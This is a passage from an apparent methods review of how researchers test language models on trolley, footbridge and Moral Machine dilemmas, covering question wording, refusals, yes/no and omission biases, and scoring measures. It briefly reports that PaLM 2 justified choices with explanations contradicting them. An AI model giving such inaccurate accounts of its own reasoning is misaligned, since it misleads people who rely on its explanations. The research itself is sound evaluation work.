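Under the explanation in the last row, the model may have learned from philosophy texts that unavoidable deaths weigh less, rather than working this out for itself, and then applied the idea to a new case. People also learn moral ideas from books, and applying one to an unfamiliar story takes more than remembering a verdict.

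A flat result needs more careful interpretation. The model may have understood the story and still hold that killing is wrong even if the victim is about to die, which is a respectable position. One way to check is to ask it, in a separate conversation, whether the man would live if nobody pushed him. If it answers correctly, it has the relevant fact but does not treat it as decisive. If it answers incorrectly, the verdict is weak evidence of its moral judgment. The result could also be flat because the model refuses on every run in both versions, which leaves no room for a lower figure and may hide a slight softening. A rating scale would be more likely to detect that than a yes-or-no question.

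A model might also react to the word "late" in the ambulance sentence, or to any unusual detail in a story it knows well, rather than to avoidability. Another pair of stories can check for this. In both, the man is healthy, and an ambulance is on its way to somebody with a sprained ankle on the other side of town. In one story it will arrive before that person's work shift ends, and in the other it will arrive too late for that. If this difference changes the verdict on pushing as much as the ambulance's timing does in the poison stories, the original change was not about avoidability.

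Human participants should read the same stories as the models, with each person reading only one, because the published figures for the footbridge come from different wording and nobody knows how much the poisoned man and the late ambulance will change people's judgments.

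## Asking the model for a verdict

Once both versions of the poisoned man's story are ready, the researcher has to decide what to ask. The same model may give different verdicts when asked "Should I push him?", "Is it permissible to push him?" and "How wrong is pushing him, from 1 to 7?" The wording affects people's answers too, but in some studies models have been much more sensitive to it.

### Choice, rating or free text

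A forced choice gives the model a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no" or two options labelled A and B. The answers are easy to score and compare with human data, but the labels can affect which one the model picks. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". A forced choice also can't show that a model would rate both options as bad, or how close the decision was.

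Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models rated each of the two courses of action separately, on scales that varied in length, direction and wording. Subtracting one average rating from the other gives a score between −1 and 1 that shows which course the model favours and how strongly. This score typically varied by about 0.14 between forms of the rating question. When the same models answered yes or no to opposite questions, the gap reached 0.9.

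With free text, the model answers in its own words, and a person or, more often, another model sorts the answers into categories. In Huang's study, the models read the story and the two courses of action, then stated a decision. Models from two different families classified 23,035 of these answers. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them, and they never assigned the same answer to opposite sides. The decisions also agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). A model can therefore give a clear verdict without fixed options if the prompt asks for one.

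### What the question means and who answers it

"Should I divert the trolley?" is a request for advice, "Is it permissible?" is only about whether morality forbids the act, and "What would you do?" is about the respondent's own conduct. A person can consistently think that diverting the trolley is permissible, that nobody is obliged to do it, and that they themselves would freeze. If people answered the question about permission and a model answered the one about advice, their answers may differ because of the questions rather than their moral views.

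The prompt can also give the model a role. Without one, the model answers as the assistant that post-training produced. As an adviser, it tells a user what to do. As a simulated participant, it answers as a person in a study would, so its answer is a prediction about people. A model can predict that most people would lie to a dying woman about her son and still advise against the lie. The adviser role suits studies of the guidance users get, and the participant role suits studies of whether models could stand in for people. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models both to advise people on decisions and to emulate them.

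The safest way to compare a model with people is to start with the same question the people answered. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the original wording, options and rating scale. But the researchers used the chatbots' websites and left the temperature at the companies' default. The companies may also add instructions there that researchers can't see.

### How many answers to collect

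If a model says "yes" with probability *p*, the proportion of "yes" answers in *n* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is 0.5, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 runs and about 3 for 1,000. Very small samples can make a model's answers look more consistent than they are. A model that says "yes" 80% of the time has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of saying it five times in a row.

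A temperature of 1 is a reasonable default for estimating these percentages. Near zero, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% looks the same as one that gives it 99%.

Running the same few vignettes many times gives little evidence of how a model would judge a new one. Huang collected 1.35 million answers, but the main comparisons rest on 18 dilemmas, and Huang calculated the uncertainty from the differences between dilemmas.

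### Refusals and evasions

Some answers contain no verdict. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* sorts replies to "should I" questions into "yes", "no", evasions and refusals. In an evasion, the model discusses the case without deciding it, for instance by explaining how complex moral choices are. In a refusal, it declines to help. The two should be coded separately because an evasion can be a sensible response to a hard case, whereas a refusal doesn't engage with the case. Refusals also need to be distinguished carefully from "no", since some of GPT-4o's refusals looked like moral verdicts.

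The result can depend on how a researcher counts these replies. OpenAI's o1-mini, asked 1,000 times whether to push the man off the footbridge, said "yes" in 40.1% of replies, said "no" in 19.4%, evaded in 7.4% and refused in 33.1%. The model favoured pushing in 40% of all replies but in 67% of those with a verdict. If it had given a verdict every time, the figure could have been anywhere from 40% to 81%. Reporting all four percentages lets readers see this range.

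Dropping refusals does little harm if they are rare and spread evenly, but they tend to cluster on particular dilemmas. In Huang's study, some companies' models refused to answer two dilemmas about vets, so Huang excluded both from the main analysis for every model. Otherwise the models' averages would have covered different sets of dilemmas.

A researcher can also press for an answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a model that refused got a standard follow-up message asking it to choose one of the options. This fills gaps in the data, but an ordinary user who accepted the refusal would never see the verdict, so researchers should keep the first reply in the record too.

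### Averaging over question forms

Since no wording is neutral, one solution is to use several and average the results. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) formalized this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one. Each scenario offered two actions. Three question templates asked the models to choose A or B, repeat the preferred action word for word, or say yes or no to whether they preferred one action over the other. Each template came in two versions with the actions swapped, making six question forms.

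For each form *z*, the action likelihood is the total probability of all replies *s* that mean the model chooses action *a*:

*p*(*a* | *z*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *z*), summed over every reply *s* that means *a*

"A" and "I would choose A" count as the same choice. Many companies don't disclose the probabilities of replies, so Scherrer and colleagues sampled each form of the question five or ten times at a temperature of 1 and estimated the probability of each action as the proportion of replies that chose it.

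The marginal action likelihood is the average over the six forms:

*p̄*(*a*) = (1/6) Σ *p*(*a* | *z*)

If a model chooses an action 90% of the time in three forms of the question and 50% of the time in the other three, its average is 70%. The researcher decides to weight every form equally, and other weights could change the result.

Entropy measures how divided the model is between the actions:

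*H*(*p̄*) = −Σ *p̄*(*a*) log₂ *p̄*(*a*)

With two actions, entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. For a 70/30 split it is 0.88. A high value can mean that the model is undecided however the researcher asks, or that it gives firm but contradictory answers to different forms. Two further measures tell these apart. The average entropy within forms (QF-E) is the mean of the six separate entropies:

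QF-E = (1/6) Σ *H*(*p*(· | *z*))

Question-form consistency (QF-C) measures how close the answers to each form are to the overall average:

QF-C = 1 − (1/6) Σ KL(*p*(· | *z*) ‖ *p̄*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all actions, of the action's probability in one form times log₂ of the ratio of that probability to the average probability. A consistency of 1 means that every form gets the same distribution of answers. The table shows the measures for three invented models.

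| | Chooses the action in three forms | In the other three | Average | Entropy of the average | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model D | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Model E | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Models C and D have the same average, but only C is undecided. D could be answering "A" every time, whichever action has that label. The entropy of the average equals QF-E plus the inconsistency, 1 − QF-C. For Model E, 0.88 = 0.73 + 0.15, so most of the entropy is present within single forms of the question.

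In the easy scenarios, most of the real models usually chose the obvious action. OpenAI's smallest models were exceptions. Somewhat like Model D, they gave firm answers that changed with the template or the order of the actions. In the hard scenarios, most models were divided, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had an average entropy of 0.7, equivalent to a split of about 80/20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely with one another, with correlations of at least 0.75. For example, all four declined to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that post-training gave these models their shared preferences, but they did not test this.

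They handled refusals by instructing models not to open with phrases such as "As an AI language model" and excluding any invalid answers that remained. If a model gave no valid answer to a form, they set its likelihood to 0.5, so a model that always refused would look like the undecided Model C. Few answers were invalid in 2023, so this probably had little effect on the results, but it would matter with a model that refuses a third of the time.

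### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Averaging hides which way the wording pushes a model. Cheung and colleagues measured this direction using pairs of questions that should get opposite answers. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The two questions are whether you leave the meeting to help and whether you stay in the meeting rather than help, and answering "no" to both gives no usable advice.

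In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) judged 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas about topics such as medically assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The other nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Omission bias is the preference for harm that comes from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm that comes from acting. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

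In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but 404 Media's figures suggest that the difference came entirely from cases in which helping required no change. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

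The second study tested 474 new participants on logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. People's answers stayed fairly stable, while the models again showed both biases. The third study had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with questions about whether it was wrong to do something or wrong not to do it. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. People no longer showed omission bias in these dilemmas, but the models still did.

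#### Where the biases come from

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases. The version without post-training showed neither, and neither did Centaur, which was trained on human answers from psychology experiments. The comparison with Centaur is important because the version without post-training may have shown no bias only because it answered almost at random. Centaur's result also suggests that the biases come from something specific to training a chatbot rather than from further training in general.

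This is good evidence about Llama 3.1. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on GPT-4o or Claude, because the companies haven't released versions without post-training. The study also doesn't identify which part of post-training is responsible. In an interview reported in Dolan (2025), *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier suggests that the common method of training on people's ratings of answers isn't enough to detect such biases. That is plausible, since a rater who sees one cautious "no" can't know that the model would also say "no" to the opposite question.

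#### Telling the two biases apart

A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a tendency to answer "no", because answering "no" to "Should I act?" also favours inaction. Also asking the opposite question, "Should I refrain?", separates the two. Suppose a model answers "yes" to acting 30% of the time and "yes" to refraining 40% of the time. The first question implies that it favours acting 30% of the time, and the second implies 60%.

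The model said "yes" to acting 30% of the time and to refraining 40% of the time. If a "no" to refraining counts as support for acting, support for acting is 30% on one question and 60% on the other. The mean is 45%, a slight lean towards inaction. Half the difference between the two figures, 15 points, is the pull towards "no". Without that pull, the model would say "yes" to acting 45% of the time and to refraining 55% of the time. A researcher who asked only about acting would have put the lean towards inaction at 20 points instead of 5.

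A tendency to favour inaction is not necessarily omission bias, because acting may be the worse choice in that story. To check, the researcher needs a second story in which inaction has the good consequences. The invented results below come from two stories about somebody who is thinking of leaving a job. In one story the new job would help more people, and in the other the present job does.

| | "Yes" to leaving | "Yes" to staying | Implied rates of leaving | Mean |
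|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving helps others | 45% | 25% | 45% and 75% | 60% |
| Staying helps others | 5% | 65% | 5% and 35% | 20% |

The model's bias towards answering "no" is 15 points in both stories. It favours leaving 40 points more often when leaving helps others, so it responds to the consequences. But averaged over both stories, it favours leaving only 40% of the time. If the stories are otherwise balanced, the 10-point shortfall from 50% is omission bias.

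This arithmetic works best when the model is not close to unanimous. Huang describes the relation with a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*))

Here *p* is the probability of favouring a course of action, *θ* is how far the model's ratings favour it, *m* is the strength of the wording's effect, and *s* is how gradually the answers change as *θ* changes. The sign before *m* depends on which of the two opposite questions the researcher asks. With *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, the two questions give 62% and 38% if the ratings are tied (*θ* = 0), a gap of 24 points. If *θ* = 0.8, they give 99% and 97%. The value of *m* is the same in both cases but barely changes the answers in the second, so a model can appear unbiased because the stories were too easy.

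### Later tests of the pull towards "no"

Huang's 2026 results show that the wording of yes-or-no questions still affects recent models, but not always in the direction that Cheung and colleagues found. With thinking mode off and "yes" listed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied support for a course of action differed by 91 points depending on whether it was asked if it approved or opposed, though some of the data were incomplete. Averaged over both orders of the options, the difference was 70 points, and half of that, 35 points, is the pull towards "no". When the answers were labelled A and B, the model showed no clear pull towards rejecting either proposal, so the word "no" seems to have been the main cause.

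OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the yes-or-no questions at its lowest reasoning setting. With neutral labels, however, it showed a 21-point pull, measured in the same way, towards affirming whatever the question proposed, approving when asked if it approved and opposing when asked if it opposed. In the yes-or-no version, an opposite pull from the words "yes" and "no" may have cancelled this out. A correction for "no" that worked for Sonnet 4.5 would therefore be wrong for Luna. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one effect of this kind.

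It is also unclear whether the pull towards "no" extends beyond moral questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts and concluded that in English they lean towards "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. This conclusion rests on a doubtful comparison between the number of "no" answers and how often a model chose the second option, such as "void", in a neutral question. The comparison works for "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" but not for "Do you disagree?", where "no" means that the clause is valid.

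Comparing the two questions directly gives a different result. Llama 3.1 8B said "yes" to 67% of the English questions about agreeing and 59% of those about disagreeing, which by the arithmetic above is a pull of 13 points towards "yes". Four of the five models had a pull of between 10 and 15 points towards "yes", while GPT-4o's was close to zero. Braun's data show that the form of the question matters outside ethics, but they aren't evidence of a general tendency to say "no".

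### Changing the story or changing the question

Researchers can also compare the effect of the question with the effect of how the story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* did this with 2,939 dilemmas posted on the same Reddit forum in early 2025. For each dilemma, four models gave one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or more information was needed. A verdict counted as flipped if it changed from one of these to another.

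Some changes affected the story. Surface edits removed a sentence or altered a detail such as the weather. Persuasion edits added a line such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Point-of-view edits retold the dilemma in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. Other changes affected only the instructions. The researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, moved the instructions into the system prompt (where developers put standing instructions), or left them out and sent only the story. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped.

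| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |
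| Nothing changed, three runs | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |

The last row gives the percentage of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict. Surface edits made no more difference than this random variation. Persuasion sometimes backfired. Narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong got slightly more blame. Moving identical instructions to another part of the prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, although GPT-4.1 was more consistent across identical runs.

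The effect of point of view is probably overstated. The retold dilemmas also came with a different question and different labels, such as "at fault" instead of the forum's "asshole", so the 24.3% reflects changes to both the story and the question.

The researchers conclude that how a model is asked for a verdict affects its answer more than how the story is told, but the two sets of figures come from different samples. They tested changes to the story on all the dilemmas, and in more than half of these the original verdict blamed the other party, a verdict that rarely flips. The table's figures for changes in asking come from 100 dilemmas chosen so that each of the four verdicts about fault was equally common. A much larger share of these verdicts held everyone or no one at fault, and such verdicts flip easily. Random variation was probably higher in this sample too. A fair comparison would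 make both kinds of change to the same dilemmas.

The 55% for prompts without instructions is probably too large for sampling alone to explain. Across the larger set of stories used to test ways of asking, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict first, and in 9.2% when given only the story. The model that sorted the answers found no verdict in about a fifth of the replies to the story alone. It may have missed some verdicts, since in a check it labeled 40% of replies "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for human raters.

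The free-text answers in Huang's study nearly always contained a clear decision, but Huang had asked for one. In the forum study, the models received only the post and often replied with sympathy and practical advice. Many people who bring a quarrel to a chatbot will write something closer to the post alone, so they may never receive the verdict that a model gives when forced to choose.

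## Running the trolley and footbridge dilemmas

Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would give the same verdict on the switch and footbridge cases, so any difference must come from another feature of the stories. Psychologists have closely studied three such features: whether the agent uses personal force, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the death was avoidable.

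| Case | Personal force | Harm as a means | Avoidable death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | Yes |
| Loop | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Footbridge, with a man already dying of poison | Yes | Yes | No |

Comparing only the switch and footbridge cases can't show whether a model responds to personal force, to harm as a means or to both.

### Personal and impersonal harm

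One of Greene's scanning studies used a set of 60 short scenarios that psychologists still use. Some are not about morality, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others describe impersonal harm, as in the switch case, or personal harm, as in the footbridge case. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave the set to 30 people and to two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each model answered every scenario 30 times at a temperature of 0.7. People and models answered whether the proposed action was appropriate and gave a reason.

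People accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm (*d* = 0.69), and so did davinci-002 (*d* = 2.23) and davinci-003 (*d* = 12.11). An effect size can be large because answers hardly vary, so the figure for davinci-003 doesn't mean that the distinction affected its answers nearly 18 times as much as people's. Neither model was more utilitarian than the human participants, and davinci-003 accepted personal harm less often than they did.

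OpenAI released both models in 2022, and Garcia and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of that generation. The results are good evidence that these early models separated the personal stories from the impersonal ones in the same direction as people. They do not identify the feature responsible, because the stories are not matched pairs and differ in setting and in who gets hurt as well as in how the harm comes about.

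The researchers then showed the answers to 230 other people, who guessed whether a person or an AI wrote each one. These readers expected machines to weigh costs and benefits. Even after the researchers shortened davinci-002's answers and added typing errors, readers took words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of AI. The models used such words often, though their verdicts were no more utilitarian than people's. The vocabulary of an answer is therefore not a reliable sign of how often a model accepts sacrifice.

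### Separating the features

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the effect of each feature separately. They took 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and asked 25 people about each. Two experts marked each story for the three features above, whether the agent's own life was at stake, and whether the agent acted on the threat (shooting down a hijacked plane) or on the potential victims (redirecting the plane towards a smaller building). For each feature, the researchers compared the average rate of "yes" answers in stories with and without it.

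| Feature | What people generally accept more readily | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Harm without it | Only ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 followed people |
| Means or side effect | Harm as a side effect | No model showed a clear preference |
| Avoidability | Harm that would have happened anyway | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1 accepted such harm much more readily than the other models |
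| Who benefits | Acts that also save the agent | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and davinci-003 leaned the other way |
| Point of intervention | Acting on the threat | GPT-4 leaned this way, but too weakly to be sure |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore reproduced only part of the human pattern. Their answers could differ between the footbridge and switch cases because of the push, without being affected by the use of the man's body as a means.

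The missing preference for side effects seems to conflict with what Fränken and colleagues found for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, but their stories included the phrase "as a means to", whereas readers of a trolley story usually have to infer whether the harm is a means or a side effect. A further test by Nie and colleagues suggests that some models couldn't make this inference. They showed davinci-002 passages from the stories and asked it to name the features. It identified personal force correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same label. On means and side effects it scored 58%, slightly below the 62.5% for always choosing the more common label. A model has to detect this distinction to use it in its verdicts, so failing to detect it could explain the missing preference. This explanation is less secure for the larger GPT-4, because Nie and colleagues did not report the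 same test for it.

The estimates also rest on few stories, written for different experiments. If most stories that involve pushing also use the victim as a means, the effects of the two features are hard to separate. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of stories may have biased the results.

GPT-4 matched the human answer on 42% of the stories, the highest figure for any model, but this understates its overall agreement with people. The possible results were "yes", "no" and divided. People were divided on 29 of the 62 stories, meaning that between 40% and 60% said "yes". GPT-4 gave one answer per story, so it could match a divided result only by writing "not sure". A model that always answered "yes" or "no" could have matched people on at most 33 stories, or 53%.

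The researchers also read the larger models' explanations for a small sample of mismatches. These models tended to recommend not acting whatever the details, even when acting would have saved more lives. They were more willing to act when they would be the one sacrificed.

### The classic pair on later models

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) presented the trolley and footbridge dilemmas to models from eight companies. They let each model discuss the dilemma, then pressed it for a decision if it had not made one.

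| Model | Pull the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | Yes | No |
| Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Declined | Declined |

Most of the models that would pull the lever said it would minimise harm. Those that refused to push mostly objected to direct or intentional killing, and Claude objected to using a person as an instrument. Gemini pointed out that the numbers were the same in both cases. Mistral's model was less reluctant in other dilemmas, saying that a man could steal a drug he couldn't afford to save his wife's life and choosing an elderly grandmother to leave behind when a lifeboat was one place short.

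The models readily recognised the trolley problem and linked it to the standard philosophical positions before choosing, so six of them may have just repeated the textbook pair of verdicts. The researchers report only one choice per model and case, which can hide as much variation as o1-mini showed when asked about the footbridge 1,000 times. The eight-model test shows that the usual human pattern was common among models in 2025, but not how consistently any of them would give it.

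#### Persian and English speakers

How strict a model looks about pushing also depends on which people it is compared with. In the 42-country survey by Awad and colleagues, about half would push the man. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* compared models with Iranian participants who had answered 12 scenarios in earlier studies, some in Persian and some in English, their second language. In a yes-or-no version of the footbridge case, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both refused to push, while 37% of the participants who read it in Persian and 35% of those who read it in English would push.

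Another version of the story offered a choice between pushing a man, flipping a switch and doing nothing. As the researchers describe the story, pushing would save five workers and the switch only three, but both models chose the switch. Among the participants, 27% chose to push, 34% chose the switch and 39% chose to do nothing.

In the paper, the models' refusal rate on the footbridge dilemma is 100%, but that figure is based on one recorded answer from each model, while the human figures come from hundreds of people.

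Both models approved of sacrifice in a scenario where a hospital director can take their own son off a ventilator to save five other patients, as did 55.5% of the participants. In another scenario, the choice was whether to use a comatose patient's organs to save five people. ChatGPT rated this 1 out of 7 for morality and Claude rated it 2. People disagreed widely, with 24% choosing the lowest rating and 18% the highest. The models' answers to the footbridge dilemma did not predict their answers to these two cases.

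Answers also changed between versions of the same model. ChatGPT 5 made the same moral choice as ChatGPT 4 in 82% of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Sonnet 3.5 in 71%.

### The Moral Machine

The trolley and footbridge dilemmas involve the same numbers of people but differ in how the victim dies. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published by Awad et al. in 2018, mostly varies who dies. In its scenarios, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the car must either continue straight and kill one group or swerve and kill another.

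A program generates the dilemmas at random within certain limits. It varies nine attributes: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness, social status, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are obeying the law, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. The researcher presents two outcomes, labelled Case 1 and Case 2, and asks which is better.

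#### Calculating the effect of one attribute

A single choice reveals little when several attributes change at once. Researchers therefore calculate an average marginal component effect (AMCE) from thousands of choices:

AMCE = *P*(spared | attribute) − *P*(spared | opposite attribute)

The preference for sparing humans over pets is the proportion of human groups that the respondent spares minus the proportion of pet groups they spare. The other attributes vary at random, so their influence should average out.

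In the simplified example below, an invented model chooses between humans and pets. Humans are the larger group in half of the dilemmas and pets in the other half.

| | Humans spared | Pets spared |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are the larger group | 100% | 0% |
| Pets are the larger group | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 80% | 20% |

The AMCE for species is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. In the same answers, the model spares the larger group in 100% of the dilemmas in the top row and 40% of those in the middle row, an average of 70%. It spares the smaller group in 30%, so the AMCE for number is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

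This works because the two kinds of dilemma are equally common. If humans were the larger group in 90% of the dilemmas, the same model would score 0.92 for species and 0.88 for number. It would appear to have almost absolute preferences for humans and for larger groups, although it chose in the same way as before. Nie and colleagues also used the AMCE, but with published stories whose features were not randomly assigned.

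#### The 2024 results

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) generated 50,000 dilemmas and put them to GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Takemoto gave GPT-4 only 10,000 because of the cost. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose one of the two cases about 95% of the time, PaLM 2 almost always and Llama 2 about 80% of the time. A larger version of Llama 2 almost never made a choice, so Takemoto left it out.

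GPT-4's strongest preferences were for humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and people who obeyed the law over those who didn't. Human respondents shared these preferences, but less strongly. GPT-3.5 also favoured larger groups and humans, and it spared women over men more often than the respondents did. Llama 2 was nearly neutral between humans and pets and preferred passengers to pedestrians. PaLM 2 differed most from the respondents overall and slightly preferred to save the smaller group.

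Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain some of its choices to save fewer people. It often answered that its choice would result in fewer deaths, although the opposite was true. It gave the same explanation when the groups were equal in size. The model may have misread the dilemma, or it may have written a common justification unrelated to its choice. A reader who saw only the explanation would have thought PaLM 2 tried to save as many people as possible.

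#### Larger models and newer versions

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models. They measured each model's distance from people by squaring the difference in AMCE for each of the nine attributes, adding the squares and taking the square root. A distance of zero means that all nine preferences match the human ones. A model that is off by 0.3 on every attribute has a distance of 0.9, and so does one that is off by 0.9 on a single attribute and matches people on the rest. The distance therefore says nothing about where a model and people disagree.

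Among open models, whose weights are public, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance from people. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for those with one to three billion. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters had a median distance of 0.9, the same as closed models.

Newer versions were not reliably closer to human preferences. Claude Sonnet's distance from them fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama's rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. GPT-4 came closest, at 0.6 in its January 2024 version, and the later GPT-4o models were mostly further away, at 0.9 to 1.0. An update could also reverse a preference. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favored sparing passengers over pedestrians, with an AMCE of 0.7, and a later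 version favored pedestrians by the same amount. People had only a slight preference for pedestrians.

Many models showed the same preferences as people, but more strongly. GPT-4's AMCE for species was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people, so in dilemmas between humans and pets it spared the humans more than 95% of the time, while people did so about 80% of the time. Its preference for larger groups was also above 0.9 and stronger than people's. All these figures come from dilemmas whose options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg found that changing such labels can change which option a model chooses.

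Together with the eight-model test, the results suggest that a model can strongly prefer saving more lives in the Moral Machine and still refuse to push someone off the footbridge. Unlike the footbridge dilemma, the Moral Machine doesn't require anyone to attack a person by hand, and in most of its dilemmas the deaths are a side effect of where the car goes.

### Are models more willing to sacrifice than people?

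Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, reached a different conclusion from Garcia and colleagues. To learn whether judges could safely use language models as aids, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas. The human answers came from published experiments and a website of absurd trolley problems. The models chose to intervene and sacrifice the smaller number in 64% of runs, compared with 52% for people.

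The overall intervention rate of 64% depends on how many answers each model gave. GPT-3.5 gave 60% of the answers and, based on the study's figures, intervened about 54% of the time, close to the human rate. GPT-4 intervened in 79% of runs and o3-mini in 76%, so most of the difference from people came from these two models.

Even the figure for GPT-3.5 depends on how the researchers scored abstentions. The model abstained in 24% of runs, and they counted these as not intervening. If they had excluded those runs, its rate would have been about 70%.

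The total also combines dilemmas with very different results. GPT-4 always diverted the trolley. In the footbridge dilemma, it abstained in half of the runs. Engel and colleagues write that it refrained from pushing in another 44%, but their overall pushing rate of 21% is possible only if GPT-4 pushed in that 44% and o3-mini pushed in essentially every run. GPT-3.5 almost never pushed.

A third dilemma asked whether a surgeon should kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. GPT-4 always chose to intervene, while GPT-3.5 refused in 93% of runs and o3-mini in 72%. To make the dilemmas comparable, the researchers added a sentence to those without a trolley, such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." The lever comes from the switch case, so this wording may have led GPT-4 to give the same answer as it did there.

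#### Telling the model which principle to follow

The researchers also tested whether instructions could change the verdicts. One instruction described human dignity as absolute and ruled out weighing lives against each other. Another allowed the models to balance dignity against the number of lives saved, and a third was to save as many lives as possible. The table shows how often the models intervened across all 41 dilemmas.

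| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Treat dignity as absolute | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity and lives | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

The absolute rule changed most of o3-mini's verdicts. It had much less effect on GPT-4 overall, though GPT-4 never chose to push the man under this rule and always did under the balancing rule. GPT-3.5 gave no verdict in 69% of runs under the absolute rule and 80% under the balancing rule.

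A few paragraphs about dignity changed most of the verdicts that had made o3-mini look utilitarian. A high rate of intervention without instructions is therefore weak evidence that a model consistently follows utilitarian principles.

The two studies disagree partly because they used different models and scenarios. Garcia and colleagues tested two models from 2022 on Greene's scenarios, while Engel and colleagues included two later models and a more varied set. Neither study can settle whether models in general are more utilitarian than people. GPT-4 and o3-mini were more utilitarian than people on these 41 dilemmas, but davinci-003 was not on Greene's personal ones.

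### Is accepting sacrifice utilitarian?

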